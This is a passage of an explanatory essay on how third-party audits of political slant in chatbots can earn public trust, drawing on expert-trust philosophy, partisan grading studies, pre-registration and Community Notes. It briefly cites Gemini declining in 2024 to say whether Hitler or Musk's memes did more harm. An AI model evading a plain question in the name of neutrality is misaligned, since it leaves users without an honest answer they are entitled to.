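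Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks these tests fail when people need them most. In long disputes, such as that over climate change, both sides have fluent speakers and people with impressive degrees. Each side says the other's experts are following the crowd or the money, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell who is right. People therefore apply the tests according to whom they already trust. Even if both understand how credentials work, someone who trusts universities will believe a professor's audit, while someone who distrusts them will look for a different expert.

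Levy's argument is weaker against chatbot audits than against climate science, because laypeople can check parts of an audit. The voter can type in the same question or call the clerk. Extending trust may also be enough if people on each side already trust one of the checkers. A member of the taxpayers' association can believe its audit for the same reason he joined, and a teacher can believe the union's, so a result that both audits reach can convince them both. This won't help people who trust nobody, or who trust a group that lies to them. Levy's remedy is to build better institutions, much as trade associations and stock exchanges helped strangers do business once personal reputation was no longer enough.

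### Experts who have to answer their critics

Alfred Moore's *Critical Elitism* accepts that experts know more than other citizens, but argues that their authority depends on public judgement, with real opportunities for protest, opposition and scrutiny. According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, Moore thinks a citizen can reasonably leave a question to experts if she has actively decided to. Experts must keep justifying themselves, and she can reject one of their decisions while still accepting their general role. On this view, she need not read the audits, provided that people who share her doubts can challenge them.

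Climate science, which Moore uses as an example, shows what answering critics can involve. In 2010, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change admitted that it had been wrong to say Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and an outside body then reviewed its procedures. An auditor of chatbots should likewise publish serious objections, reply to them and correct its mistakes where people will see the correction.

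*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy preprint, extends Moore's argument to the journalists, podcasters and civic groups who pass knowledge on to the public. It opposes using AI to censor or demote misinformation, arguing that this treats some citizens as inferior judges of the truth and suppresses disputes that might expose the censors' mistakes. An auditor who only publishes results avoids most of this criticism, because the chatbot's answers stay available and anyone can dispute the audit. The criticism would apply in full if the law required developers to adopt the auditor's verdicts.

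Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that outside organisations should verify developers' claims about their models and assess how clearly they explain their handling of disputed questions. But he does not want a single group of experts to decide for every company what counts as evidence or truth.

Open criticism also has a weakness, which *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* calls the symmetry problem: dishonest groups can copy whatever honest ones do to win trust. According to the preprint, there is probably no reliable way to tell them apart in most cases, but pretending there is one would be worse. This view may understate the danger of well-funded deception. Levy points out that the tobacco industry paid for a great deal of research, partly to cultivate friendly experts. A chatbot developer could pay a friendly auditor to dispute every unwelcome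 finding until the public stopped trying to follow the argument. Open records offer some protection, because anyone who asked a chatbot the same questions that week might catch an auditor who invented its answers.

### Checkers with something to gain

Many checkers have a stake in what they find. NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI developers, so it can benefit when they worry about unreliable sources. The Media Research Center has campaigned against liberal media bias since 1987, and evidence that chatbots lean left supports its message. These interests don't make either group wrong, and a group that expects a fault may look where others would not.

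Fox News published the Center's criticism of chatbots alongside a small test, which used the question "What are the latest major developments involving Graham Platner?" Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, had written crude comments on Reddit, and Fox had just reported on more of them. According to Fox, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude largely ignored the controversy.

Readers can grade the chatbots' answers again because Fox printed the question and described the answers. Gemini referred vaguely to scrutiny of Platner's "past online footprint", ChatGPT said the old posts were back at the centre of the campaign, and Claude mentioned an earlier controversy over a post in which he called himself a communist. All three pass if an answer only has to mention his online past, but fail if it has to describe the newly reported comments. Fox also gave weight to whether the chatbots cited its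 own story, which is a poor measure of balance. One question about one Democrat cannot reveal a partisan slant, and testing for one would require asking many times about embarrassing stories from both parties.

The Media Research Center could check NewsGuard's finding that chatbots often cite partisan sites if it had the prompts, the answers and the list of sites. It could remove any site it thought NewsGuard had misclassified and count again. Voters don't have to do this themselves, as long as each group's opponents have the data and a motive to look for mistakes. But the data can't show how a chatbot would have answered questions the auditor chose not to ask.

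### Graders from both parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall studied perceived slant by having ordinary Americans grade AI models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people then compared the answers head to head, without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 180,126 evaluations.

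*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which came closest to neutral. The Democrats' judgment is more telling, because hostility to Republicans can't explain why they thought the answers favoured their own party.

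Comparing answers side by side can also help people notice omissions. On the death penalty, one of Alibaba's models produced a case for abolition that didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, while one of Google's gave strong arguments from both sides. Someone who read only the Alibaba answer might not have noticed what was missing. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers and trusted them more.

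*AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round, from late summer 2025, in which people rated Grok the most left-leaning model. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. This seems to conflict with Rathje's finding that people enjoy chatbots that agree with them. The results may differ because Hall's participants judged finished answers, whereas Rathje's had conversations about their own opinions.

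Perceived slant is a poor guide to accuracy, however, because a mixed panel may dislike a true statement and approve of an evasive one. Hall himself illustrates the danger of putting neutrality above all else with Gemini, which in February 2024 would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm. He also discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which makes its own AI models, and to the investment firm a16z crypto, on matters unrelated to the research. Anyone who distrusts his conclusions can download the study's data and reanalyse it.

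### Opponents who agree on the test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would support each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, used it with Matthew Killingsworth. Kahneman had found that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. They reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, and reported in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023) that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people.

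The taxpayers' association and the teachers' union could do the same for the tax cap. They would agree on the questions, the grading rules and how large a difference would count as a slant, and each would write down what it expected to find. But they might leave out the questions they couldn't agree on, which could be the ones that matter most. They could also share a blind spot, such as tenants, whose rents may depend on the tax but whom neither group represents.

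Auditors should also publish their plan before they collect any answers, which is called pre-registration. An auditor who tries five grading rules and reports only the most striking result is likely to mislead people. If each rule has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Medicine offers some evidence that pre-registration matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after researchers had to register their trials publicly, only 2 reported one. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

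### Rewarding unexpected agreement

The social network X uses a different method for Community Notes, the explanations that volunteers attach to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In simplified form, its software predicts a rating as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the software infers from past ratings. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for shared viewpoints. X publishes a note if i_n is high enough.

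Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp. One note pleases 90% of that camp and 10% of the other, and another pleases 70% of both camps. The first would win a simple vote by 74% to 70%. X's method favours the second, because shared viewpoints explain much of the support for the first. An audit could use the same method to decide which answers count as slanted.

But many disputes never produce such agreement. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes were never published. An audit with the same rule might produce no findings on the most divisive questions, and people who usually disagree can still agree on something false.

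### Support for disclosure on the right

Re-analysis is easier when developers disclose how they build and test their models, and some conservatives as well as liberals call for such disclosure. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* urges Congress to make the largest developers publish the values they train into their models, later changes that shape the answers, and the results of tests for ideological neutrality. Veterans of Donald Trump's first administration founded the institute, which is convinced that chatbots lean left but does not want the government to decide where companies "set the ideological dial".

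People on the left who worry about Musk's influence over Grok could support the same law.

### Do people use ratings?

Even a trusted rating may have little effect on readers. Kevin Aslett, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2022) encouraged a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which shows credibility labels beside links. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sources, and the labels did not reduce false beliefs about major news stories. The people who had been reading the most misinformation showed signs of improvement. Most of the participants would probably never have installed the extension without the researchers' encouragement.

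Explanations may win more trust than labels. In an experiment with 1,810 Americans, Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that people on both sides of politics trusted community notes more than plain warnings that a post was misleading. The difference came mainly from the notes' explanations, rather than from greater trust in the volunteers who wrote them. An audit of the tax cap answers should therefore show the voter the argument the chatbot left out, along with any score.

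Ratings can also work without many readers. Judith Hibbard and colleagues (2005) studied a public report that compared the quality of 24 Wisconsin hospitals. Those hospitals improved their obstetric care more than hospitals without public scores did. The report did not noticeably change where patients went, so concern for their reputation seems to have been enough to make the hospitals improve. Chatbot developers may respond the same way if journalists and large customers read the ratings, even if the voter never does.
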